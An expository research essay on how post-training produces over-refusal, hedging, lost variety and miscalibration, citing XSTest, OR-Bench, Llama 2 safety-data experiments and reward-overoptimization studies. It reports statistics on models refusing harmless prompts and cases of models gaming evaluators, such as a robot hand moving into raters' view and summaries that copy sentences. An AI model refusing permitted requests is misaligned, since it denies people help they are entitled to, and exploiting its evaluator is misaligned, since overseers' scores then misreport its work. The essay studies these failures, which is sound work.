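A user who describes a rash and asks whether it could be shingles might get an answer buried in warnings, a page of general remarks about skin, or just an apology. All three count as hedging if the model could have answered directly without harm. They need separate names because researchers measure them differently and they may have different causes:

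| Behaviour | Invented reply to "What kills weeds in a gravel path?" |
|---|---|
| Qualified wording | "Boiling water may work, but results vary and you should consult a professional." |
| Evasive non-answer | "Weed control is a complex subject, and people have many views on it." |
| Needless refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with killing." |

Needless refusals are the easiest to count. The best-known tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, use prompts that *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes as harmless in context but containing risky-looking language. XSTest includes homonyms ("shoot a photo"), figures of speech ("kill time") and harmless targets ("kill weeds"). OR-Bench has 80,000 automatically generated prompts, a smaller set of hard ones, and some truly toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything.

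Many studies detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". *FalseReject* (2025) criticises this method for missing subtle refusals and uses an AI judge to sort replies into direct refusals, safe partial answers and full answers. The middle group should catch some evasive replies. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) tests several wordings of the same request to see whether a small change turns an answer into a refusal. None of these tests is designed to count needless warnings within answers, so there is much less evidence about hedging than about refusals.

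### How refusals spread to harmless prompts

When developers add harmful prompts paired with refusals to the SFT set, the model learns to predict a refusal from whatever these prompts have in common. That includes harmful intent, but also words such as "kill", as in the Linux example, and phrases such as "can you help me".

Suppose 100 of the prompts contain "kill". Of these, 98 ask for help with violence and get a refusal, and two are harmless and get an answer. A model that went by the word alone would minimise its loss by refusing 98% of the time. Its average loss on the choice between refusing and answering would be 0.098 nats, which is the most it could remove by learning to tell the two groups apart. With 50 prompts of each sort, it could remove up to 0.693 nats, about seven times as much. If none of the harmless prompts contained "kill", the model could refuse every prompt with that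 word and have zero loss on that choice.

A pretrained model can already tell weeds from people, but this mixture puts little pressure on it to use that knowledge.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how training on a harmful prompt also changes the model's replies to other prompts, especially those it processes in a similar way. In the paper's experiments, safety training made two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters resist more than 90% of attacks, but the models also rejected over 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. These needless refusals appeared early in fine-tuning.

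Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested the explanation by removing the harm from training prompts and keeping the rest. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request for help opening the cabinet legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 4% of these cleaned-up prompts. After SFT in which the harmful examples carried 20% of the weight in the loss, it refused 71%, and when they carried all the weight, it refused every one. Refusals became less common as the researchers reworded the prompts to be less like the originals.

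### Raising the dose of safety data

Two experiments from 2023 varied the amount of safety data while keeping the training method fixed. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. GPT-3.5 had written the safety answers, most of which were refusals.

Bianchi and colleagues found that adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples to the training set made models much less harmful. With 2,000 examples, about 9% of the total, LLaMA 7B responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. Scores on general tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem. Bianchi's team suspects the training set contained too few harmless prompts resembling harmful ones.

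*Llama 2* (2023) describes a larger version of this experiment, in which Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples and varied the number of added safety examples from none to all of about 100,000. Meta places the experiment in the RLHF stage but cites the recipe for SFT.

Adding more safety data made the model wrongly refuse more prompts. Even with all the safety data, it wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", which is a sweet. A measured refusal rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of test prompts.

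One of Meta's examples shows qualified wording turning into refusal. The user asks for "spicy" jokes for a comedy roast, an event where people insult the guest of honour for fun. Without safety data, the model just told jokes. The last two columns are scores from Meta's reward models, which it used here to evaluate the replies:

| Share of safety data used | Reply | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
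|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | A joke and a warning | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 10% | A joke and a warning | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 25% | A refusal, then milder jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 50% | A refusal and advice | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 100% | A refusal and advice | 0.93 | 0.38 |

This is only one prompt, but Meta reports that the model generally became more conservative when harmless prompts contained offensive or sensitive words.

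The Llama 2 models became known for needless refusals. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) found that the 13-billion-parameter chat model complied with only 5.5% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, and suggested heavy safety fine-tuning as a possible reason. That model had also gone through RLHF, so we can't tell from the figure alone which stage was responsible.

For its next models, Meta added borderline examples to both SFT and DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that these examples helped keep false refusals low. It also reports that the 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to reach similar safety, so the right proportion may depend on model size.

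### The form of the refusal

The wording of the example refusals also affects the result. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful prompts, and changed only the replies to the harmful prompts. Some replies contained a stock refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", some only explained what was wrong with the request, and some did both. An AI judge then counted how often the models answered harmless XSTest prompts and harmful prompts from a test called AdvBench:

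| Replies to harmful prompts in training | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless answered | Harmful answered | Mistral 7B: harmless answered | Harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and reason | 39% | 2% | 49% | 1% |
| Refusal only | 48% | 3% | 56% | 5% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reason | 44% | 2% | 55% | 3% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 75% | 4% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 4% | 83% | 6% |

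Removing the stock refusal greatly reduced needless refusals, with a small increase in harmful answers on some tests. The same pattern appeared in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and with larger safety sets.

The "Thank you" row is the most surprising, because a polite phrase did nearly as much damage as an explicit refusal. Presumably the phrase appeared only in replies to harmful prompts, so the model learned to follow it with cautious text. When the researchers asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the model trained with this phrase thanked the user and recommended a plumber, while the model trained on reasons alone explained how to use epoxy putty. So example answers can teach evasive replies as well as refusals.

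Kim and Kim also tested whether refusals attach to particular words. They took the safety set containing only reasons and added a stock refusal to the roughly 51 replies whose prompts contained one chosen word. They repeated this for five words, and tested each model on 50 harmless prompts per word. Here is how often Llama 3.1 8B answered, with the results for the four other words averaged:

| Word in the harmless prompt | No stock refusals | Stock refusals for another word | Stock refusals for this word |
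|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| Kill | 82% | 82.5% | 76% |
| Money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| Steal | 64% | 65.5% | 52% |
| Shoot | 88% | 88.5% | 72% |

Compliance was always lowest for the word that the researchers had paired with refusals. But the drop for "kill" was only about three prompts, and the model answered fewer prompts about money whichever word they paired with refusals. The refusals were therefore partly tied to the word and partly more general.

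### Choosing better harmless examples

If the problem is a shortage of harmless look-alikes, adding them should help more than adding ordinary questions. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, a public instruction set, with only 248 examples based on their cleaned-up prompts. They did this for SFT and for reinforcement learning with a rule that checks whether a reply is harmful:

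| Training | Harmless examples | Refused: everyday requests | Refused: hard OR-Bench prompts | Harmful prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5% | 17% | 86% |
| SFT | General | 57% | 99.9% | 1% |
| SFT | Look-alikes | 21% | 59% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | General | 7% | 98% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | Look-alikes | 4% | 57% | 25% |

The look-alikes greatly reduced needless refusals under both methods, but they also made models refuse fewer harmful prompts, so part of the improvement came from models refusing less overall. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the level before training, but in their figures, refusals with SFT remain well above that level.

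These numbers are also more extreme than a developer would accept. The SFT model trained with general examples refused 96% of school maths problems, and the researchers detected refusals by keyword, which can miscount them. The comparison under reinforcement learning is still useful because changing the harmless examples changed the refusal rate while the scoring rule stayed the same. It doesn't fully rule out evaluator error, because if the rule also scored replies to harmless prompts, it could have scored a needless refusal as a good answer.

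### Reinforcement learning can reduce abstention

RLVR usually makes models say "I don't know" less often, so reinforcement learning does not always make models more cautious. Saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable question is not hedging, because no direct answer is possible, but how often models say it is a useful test of whether training makes them more cautious.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that all four models it tested refused unanswerable questions significantly less often after training with PPO. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested the Tülu models at each stage of training and also found that they abstained less after RLVR on maths and checkable instructions.

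An ordinary correctness reward would favor guessing over abstaining, because a guess with a 2% chance of being right earns 0.02 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted how many factual questions models left unanswered. The sets of questions differed between families, so only figures in the same row are comparable:

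| Family | Instruction-tuned model | After SFT on reasoning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 480 | – | 81 |

In both Qwen families, nearly all of the loss of abstention had already occurred at the SFT stage, although Tu and colleagues call it part of an "RLVR tax". They acknowledge that SFT on reasoning can have similar effects. The SFT examples came from R1, so the Qwen models may have learned R1's tendency to always answer.

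The extra attempts weren't always useful. On questions that all the compared models attempted, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.0%, while DeepSeek's rose from 27.5% to 34.6%.

Developers can reverse the effect by changing the reward and the questions. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* describes a reward of 1 for correctly answering an answerable question or refusing an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses GRPO to train a small model to abstain and say what information is missing.

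Suppose a model gets one point for refusing an unanswerable question or correctly answering an answerable one, and zero otherwise. This reward can encourage needless refusals even if every score is correct. Let u be the chance that a question is unanswerable, and p the chance that the model gets it right if it is answerable. Refusing earns u on average, and answering earns (1 − u)·p. If u is 30% and p is 40%, refusing earns 0.30 and answering earns 0.28, so the model does better by refusing even though the question is probably answerable.

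Models trained to abstain sometimes do so when they could have answered correctly. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Trust-Align 7B, which was trained through preference optimization to answer only from retrieved documents. Its accuracy on answerable questions was 24.5%, compared with 57.9% for the model it was based on. It declined 401 answerable questions, and the original model answered 52.4% of those correctly. Some of these refusals may be consistent with its instructions, since the model might know an answer that the documents don't contain.

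Reinforcement learning has no fixed effect on caution. Under the RLHF objective, the odds of a refusal relative to a direct answer rise only if the refusal scores higher. To explain hedging in RLHF models, we need to know which replies raters preferred and which ones reward models scored higher.

### Did raters reward evasion?

Bai, Jones and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). For the harmlessness set, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and saw two replies at each step. Models trained with RLHF for helpfulness alone were much easier to provoke into harmful replies than models trained on both sets. Bai and colleagues also warned that focusing too much on avoiding harm can produce "safe"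 replies that don't meet the user's needs.

Anthropic's next paper on the subject, *Constitutional AI* (2022), reports that the earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. The paper attributes this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful requests.

This is direct testimony from people who had the data, and it supports an evaluator effect. But the raters weren't necessarily wrong. They were right to prefer an evasive reply over a plan for a bank robbery. The error could have come later, if a reward model trained on many such choices also gave evasive replies high scores on harmless but controversial questions. In that case, a lopsided choice of prompts would have caused the reward model's error, and reinforcement learning would have exploited it. This would still be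 an evaluator effect by the perfect-evaluator test, because a flawless evaluator would have preferred direct answers to the harmless questions.

Meta's reward scores for the comedy roast fit this explanation. The safety reward model scored a joke with a warning at 0.18 and a refusal at 0.94, so optimizing that score alone would have strongly favoured refusing. The helpfulness model scored the joke higher, so the outcome would depend on the balance between the two scores.

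For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic replaced human judgements of harmlessness with an AI model's. It wanted an assistant that is never evasive and that explains its objections when it refuses a request. The change shows that Anthropic took the evaluator explanation seriously, but it isn't a clean test of that explanation. The method also has a supervised stage that trains the model on revised answers, so both the scores and the examples changed. Kim and Kim later reduced needless refusals just by replacing stock refusals with reasons in the supervised fine-tuning examples.

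Of the RLHF side effects discussed so far, hedging has the weakest evidence for a cause outside the evaluator. Models lost variety and some of their calibration even in experiments with correct or uninformative rewards. No comparable experiment shows hedging increasing under a correct reward in ordinary chat, and correct rewards in RLVR mostly made models more assertive.

The evidence on causes is better for needless refusals than for evasive non-answers or qualified wording. Several SFT experiments show that the data mixture alone can produce needless refusals, but not how much it contributed to them in models that then went through RLHF. The most direct explanation of evasive non-answers attributes them to the raters. There is hardly any controlled evidence on what causes qualified wording, and if raters dislike expressed doubt, training on their scores should reduce it.

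## How much of the damage do evaluators cause after all?

The most direct explanation of evasive assistants is that raters rewarded evasive replies. Raters may also cause more of the lost variety and poor calibration than the experiments with correct or uninformative rewards suggest, because those experiments don't show how much biased scores matter in ordinary RLHF.

An evaluator can contribute in three ways, and only one of them involves a mistake:

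| Case | Example | Would more accurate scores help? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited error | A reward model gives a wrong answer a high score because it is long | Yes |
| Faithful taste | Raters honestly prefer a familiar joke, and the model tells it to everyone | No, the scores already report what raters like |
| Unasked question | Raters judge one joke at a time and never learn that the last hundred users got the same one | No, a score for a single joke can't express the problem |

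The cases can combine. Suppose users ask for a random number from 1 to 10. The numbers 4 and 7 are equally good answers. The spread over many replies matters, but nobody asks the raters about it. If 52% of raters happen to pick 7 over 4, the reward gap is 0.08. With β at 0.01, that gap multiplies the odds of 7 over 4 by about 3,000.

### The wedding parties

Researchers at OpenAI once accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model that scored how positive a text sounded. Whatever the prompt, the story ended up at a wedding party. The plot usually got there in a reasonable way, but at least once the model broke off, inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time, shared this as an anecdote without figures, and the team had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset.

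The reward model probably measured sentiment poorly and gave weddings more confident positive scores than other happy events, so a wedding scored highest however the story began. This is a clear case of an exploited evaluator producing sameness. But text-davinci-002 had different stock endings for different kinds of prompt, so a single overrated subject can't explain its behaviour.

Even here, the evaluator's error explains why the stories shift toward weddings, but only part of how far they shift. Suppose a reward model scores weddings 0.3 points higher than other, equally good happy endings, and the reference model ends 2% of its happy stories with a wedding. At the objective's maximum, that share rises to 2.7% with β at 1, to 29% with β at 0.1, and to practically 100% with β at 0.02. The same error has a much larger effect when β, the weight of the penalty, is small.

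### A taste for familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that mode collapse can start with raters who make no mistakes. Psychologists have found that people prefer things they have seen before, and that text seems truer and better to them when it is easy to process. Zhang and Yu's team therefore expected raters to favour conventional replies, a tendency they call typicality bias.

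A perfect reward model would not remove the bias, because it would accurately predict what raters prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more ratings wouldn't help either.

Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α·log π_ref(y)

where r_true is how good the answer really is, and log π_ref(y) measures how typical it is by how probable a pretrained model finds it. The number α sets how much typicality counts.

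To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each reply's correctness and helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and calculated each reply's average log probability per token. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to see whether the more typical reply tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

More typical replies won more often. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from the base model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from another base model, GLM 4.5, each with a margin of ±0.07. At these values, a reply that is one standard deviation more typical than its rival wins about 59 or 60% of the time instead of 50%. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness lowered the estimates to 0.46 and 0.49.

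Some of α could reflect good judgement rather than bias. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity or organisation, and clear writing may also be easier for a language model to predict.

Zhang and colleagues also tested five base models on four other datasets. The models assigned a higher probability to the preferred reply 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This evidence is weaker because the researchers couldn't match these pairs for correctness, and GPT-4 was the judge in one dataset. Raters probably have some preference for familiar text, but its strength is uncertain.

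### From a mild taste to one joke

Putting the biased reward into the formula for the best model gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( [r_true(y) + α·log π_ref(y)] / β )

The exponential of (α/β)·log π_ref(y) is π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, so

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them. The best model's probabilities for these answers are then the reference model's probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled. When α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, so probability shifts from rare answers to common ones, as it would with a low temperature applied to whole answers.

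Suppose the reference model outputs three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and the probabilities become 96.6%, 3.2% and 0.2%.

That calculation has a flaw, though. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, but the derivation uses the log probability of the whole answer. For a joke of 100 tokens, the average is a hundredth of the total, so the matching α is 0.0057 and the exponent is only 1.057. The table gives the share of the most common joke both ways:

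| β | No bias | α = 0.57 applied to the whole joke | α = 0.57 applied to the average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 59% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 97% | 51% |
| 0.01 | 50% | almost 100% | 59% |
| 0.001 | 50% | almost 100% | 97% |

Serious harm requires both a bias and a weak penalty. Without the bias, even the weakest penalty leaves the relative probabilities of equally good jokes unchanged. With the penalty weight β at 1, the bias has little effect. How weak the penalty must be depends on which version of α is right, and the one in the last column fits the measurements better.

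The bias can still matter for long replies. The three jokes are almost equally typical per token, but real replies often differ more. A difference of one standard deviation adds about 0.35 points to the more typical reply's reward, which multiplies its odds by about 33 when β is 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues say that typicality bias plays a central role in mode collapse, but a regression and a derivation can't show how much it contributes in a real run. A direct test would train two models with the same settings, one on the original rewards and one on rewards with the typicality term subtracted.

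### How much variety was left for the raters to remove?

The researchers also measured variety at different stages of Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to continue poems, and turned the results into embeddings. The score is 100% minus the average similarity between embeddings:

| Stage | Variety of poems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% |
| After SFT | 20.8% |
| After DPO | 10.8% |

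SFT removed 24.6 of the 34.6 points of variety lost, or about 71%. It doesn't use preference ratings, so a bias in those ratings can't have caused that part directly. Bias in Tulu's preference data explains at most the other 29%, which also includes the effects of everything else about the DPO stage. But DPO removed about half of the variety that remained after SFT, so the ratings could still have done serious damage.

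Raters' taste may get into SFT through the example answers, as may have happened with text-davinci-002, but a developer could avoid the loss of variety by choosing different examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that SFT has no built-in tendency toward collapse. Depending on the model and the dataset, the outputs can be more varied than the target.

### Asking for several answers at once

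Zhang and colleagues recover variety by changing the prompt, a method they call verbalized sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. They reason that a collapsed model gives its most typical reply to any request, but the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied list.

One of their prompts asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye,". Asked directly, the model kept writing about a woman named Elara who had vanished from her partner's bed. With verbalized sampling, it wrote separate stories about a friend emailing to say he was moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

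In creative writing, the method gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly. After DPO, Tulu's poems kept 66.8% of the base model's variety with the method and 23.8% with direct requests. Larger models gained more than smaller ones, whose writing sometimes got worse.

Much of the benefit may come just from asking for several answers. Human judges rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

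| Task | One answer | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list gave nearly the whole gain for jokes but almost none for stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found verbalized sampling about as good as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. On simple questions with many valid answers, with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% when a similar prompt also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

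Asking a model for five answers instead of one (verbalized sampling) recovers much of the variety missing from its ordinary replies, but this doesn't show that raters caused the loss. The method could work just as well if the loss came from clipping or from a few repetitive teachers in the SFT data.

### One score for people who disagree

A reward model usually gives each answer one score, even when raters want different things. Suppose 60% of raters always want a short reply and 40% always want a thorough one. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to their choices gives a reward gap of about 0.41 in favour of the short reply. The gap would be the same if every rater were torn and chose the short reply 60% of the time.

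*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) presents an impossibility result showing that RLHF with a single reward can't align a model with sufficiently diverse preferences. It proposes a max-min objective instead, to improve the result for whichever group is served worst.

Optimization then increases the majority's advantage, as in the "Certainly!" example. If the reference model writes each kind of reply half the time, 60% of the trained model's replies are short when β is 1, but 98.3% are short when β is 0.1.

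No rater has made a mistake here, and the reward model has fitted their choices correctly, but the information about who wanted which reply is missing. Even the 60–40 split at β = 1 would serve people badly, because those who always want a thorough reply would get a short one most of the time. More careful rating can't fix this, but asking users what they want or training separate reward models for different groups might.

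### Reward models that favour high confidence

Evaluators have a clearer effect on the confidence a model states. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, used replies from RewardBench, a test set for reward models that pairs preferred replies with rejected ones. They made two copies of a reply and added a random confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models they tested consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the reply.

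This looks like an error in the reward models rather than a preference of the raters. As Leng and colleagues note, preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so raters had hardly ever judged them. The reward models must have generalised from something else in the data.

To correct a reward model, the researchers trained it further on replies with added confidence scores. It learned to prefer high confidence on replies people had chosen and low confidence on replies they had rejected. The researchers then ran PPO on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using about 20,000 prompts. In some runs, a quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked the model to state its confidence.

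Here are the calibration errors for Llama 3 8B when it answered directly:

| Questions | SFT | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence requests | Same, with corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 |
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 |
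| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 |

The last two columns give the most direct evidence of an evaluator effect, because the prompts and the training method stayed the same and only the reward model changed. The corrected reward model gave a lower calibration error on all six sets, by 0.02 to 0.15. It did so for Mistral 7B as well.

It is less clear that ordinary PPO makes stated confidence worse. Leng and colleagues write that it raises calibration error, but their table mostly contradicts this for Llama 3. PPO had a lower error than SFT in nine of twelve comparisons, counting both direct answers and answers with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy usually rose too, which reduces overconfidence even if stated confidence stays the same. The reward model's bias seems to cause most of its harm when the model has to give confidence scores during training, because it can then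 learn to inflate them.

The correction also improved the usefulness of the scores less than the calibration errors suggest. On CommonsenseQA, right answers had a higher stated confidence than wrong ones in about 59% of comparisons after SFT, 51% after PPO with confidence requests, and 56% with the corrected reward model (counting ties as half). Much of the improvement in calibration must therefore come from the model stating lower confidence overall.

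### Raters' dislike of expressed doubt

Most users see a model's words rather than its confidence scores. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities, varying the phrase that introduced the answer. Plain statements averaged 4.03, answers with confident phrases such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and answers with uncertain phrases such as "I think it's" averaged −1.86.

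The same researchers then looked at four datasets used to train this reward model, most of them built from human judgements. Confident phrases were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), so the judges didn't favour confidence. Uncertain phrases were also more common in rejected texts (5.02%) than in chosen ones (4.47%). In direct comparisons, uncertain texts won 9% less often than plain ones.

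The raters mildly disliked expressions of doubt, and the reward model seems to have exaggerated this. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 5.89 between plain and uncertain phrases implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the raters' actual preference, because the texts in the datasets differed in many ways besides these phrases. A plain answer can also deserve its higher score when it is right and the question is easy. Still, a gap that large would strongly push a model to stop expressing doubt.

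The models' behaviour fits this. In the GPT-3 family, the base and supervised versions used more uncertain phrases than confident ones, while the RLHF version used more confident ones. Leaving out doubt also affects users, who relied on statements that expressed neither confidence nor doubt nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on confident ones.

This complicates the evaluator explanation of hedging. Raters may have rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, but on factual questions their choices discourage "I think" and "maybe". An RLHF model can therefore refuse too often and also express too little doubt.

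### Training with a deliberately bad evaluator

If biased scores were the main reason models lose calibration, a very biased reward should do obvious damage. Sahoo (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. The prompts suggested a wrong answer, and the model earned 1 point for agreeing with it, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging. It could also earn up to half a point for confident language. Training ran for 750 steps of GRPO with β = 0.1.

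On 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, these were the results:

| Model | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.097 | 55.6% |
| SFT on correct trivia answers | 0.099 | 53.9% |
| GRPO rewarding agreement | 0.103 | 54.9% |

The rise of 0.006 is well within chance (p = 0.38), so the word "collapse" in the title describes something the experiment didn't find. But the result doesn't rule out damage from evaluators. Before training, the model had corrected the planted mistake in two of three sample prompts, and Sahoo thinks this resistance weakened the effect. Also, part of the reward was for confident wording, but the experiment measured token probabilities, so the model could have started to sound much surer without any change in these figures.

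### What evaluators leave unexplained

Evaluators can explain much of what a model converges on and some of how much variety it loses. Their preference for familiar text can determine which of several good answers survives, and an error in their judgments can lead a model to steer every story to a wedding. In the Tulu poems, at most about 29% of the loss can come directly from biased preference ratings. This isn't a general estimate, since Kirk and colleagues found a large loss between SFT and PPO in their summarisers. But models can also lose variety without any evaluator preference or error, as when a model keeps only one of two equally rewarded numbers, or when clipping narrows its outputs under rewards assigned by coin flip.

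Rewarding only correct answers is enough to make a model's token probabilities too extreme, and there is little evidence yet of how much biased ratings add to this. The confidence a model states depends more on the evaluator, since replacing the reward model changed it while the rest of the training stayed the same. Yet stated confidence was also almost uninformative after training with a checker that graded final answers correctly.

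When a model hedges by evading the question, raters are still the best explanation, and they may also have contributed to needless refusals. But raters' dislike of expressed doubt can't explain why an RLHF model surrounds a simple fact with warnings. Those warnings more likely come from the example answers the model was trained on or from a separate reward for safety, such as the one Meta used for Llama 2.

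## Could these side effects have been predicted from what the training signal rewards?

People often try to predict a model's faults by working out what the evaluator rewards by mistake and expecting the trained model to drift toward it. This method has worked well for faults such as sycophancy. It works much less well for lost variety and extreme token probabilities, because both can appear even when the evaluator makes no mistakes.

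### The case for tracing

Nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a kind reply, so RLHF has people judge examples instead. Casper and colleagues count this as one of its advantages, since recognising good behaviour is easier than demonstrating it or writing a reward by hand. But the difficulty of specifying good behaviour still leads to errors in the judgements, and optimization then favours outputs that people mistakenly rate highly. If this fully explains RLHF's faults, they should appear only where the evaluator errs.

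Concern about badly specified objectives in AI is older than RLHF, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) traces it back to 1960. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In an early example with human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but the raters saw only a flat image. Casper and colleagues describe how the robot learned to move its hand into the raters' line of sight instead of toward the object, because the raters couldn't tell the difference.

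*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) found something similar in text. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the models summarised articles by copying whole sentences, and raters preferred these summaries even to human-written ones. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and they suspected that some raters used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with the raters only 46% of the time.

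This diagnosis also suggested a remedy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and checked their work throughout the project. Raters then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons between two summaries, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The new models were also larger and trained on different data, so the improvement in summaries can't be attributed to better ratings alone. Still, looking for the evaluator's mistakes had led the researchers to a real problem they could work on.

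### Reward-model overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best measurements of what happens when a model exploits its evaluator, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of tests they wanted, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used its labels on pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimized a language model against a proxy, with either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold model's score.

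The gold score rose at first and then fell, even though the proxy score kept improving. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed these formulas, where a and b are constants fitted to the data:

- Best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)
- PPO: d · (a − b·log d)

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25. Best-of-148 has a KL divergence of about 4, so d is 2 and the gold score is 1. Best-of-22,000 has a divergence of about 9, so d is 3 and the gold score falls to 0.75. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, which delays the decline.

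Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it at values up to 60,000. The formula remained accurate, and they call this a true advance prediction. In another test, they trained language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. Both reached their highest gold score at almost the same divergence, so the damage depended more on the evaluator than on model size. This result fits the tracing view, though a comparison of two sizes is limited evidence.

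*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in DPO and related methods. The PPO formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues use a classification of Goodhart effects to explain the curve. In the simplest case, the proxy score is the true quality plus random noise. If quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point above average in true quality. Choosing a higher proxy score still helps in this case, so a falling gold score needs another explanation. Perhaps longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, and the model extends this rule to lengths where the rule no longer holds.

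Knowing about one such bias may not be enough to prevent the decline. Correcting for length in the DPO study didn't eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

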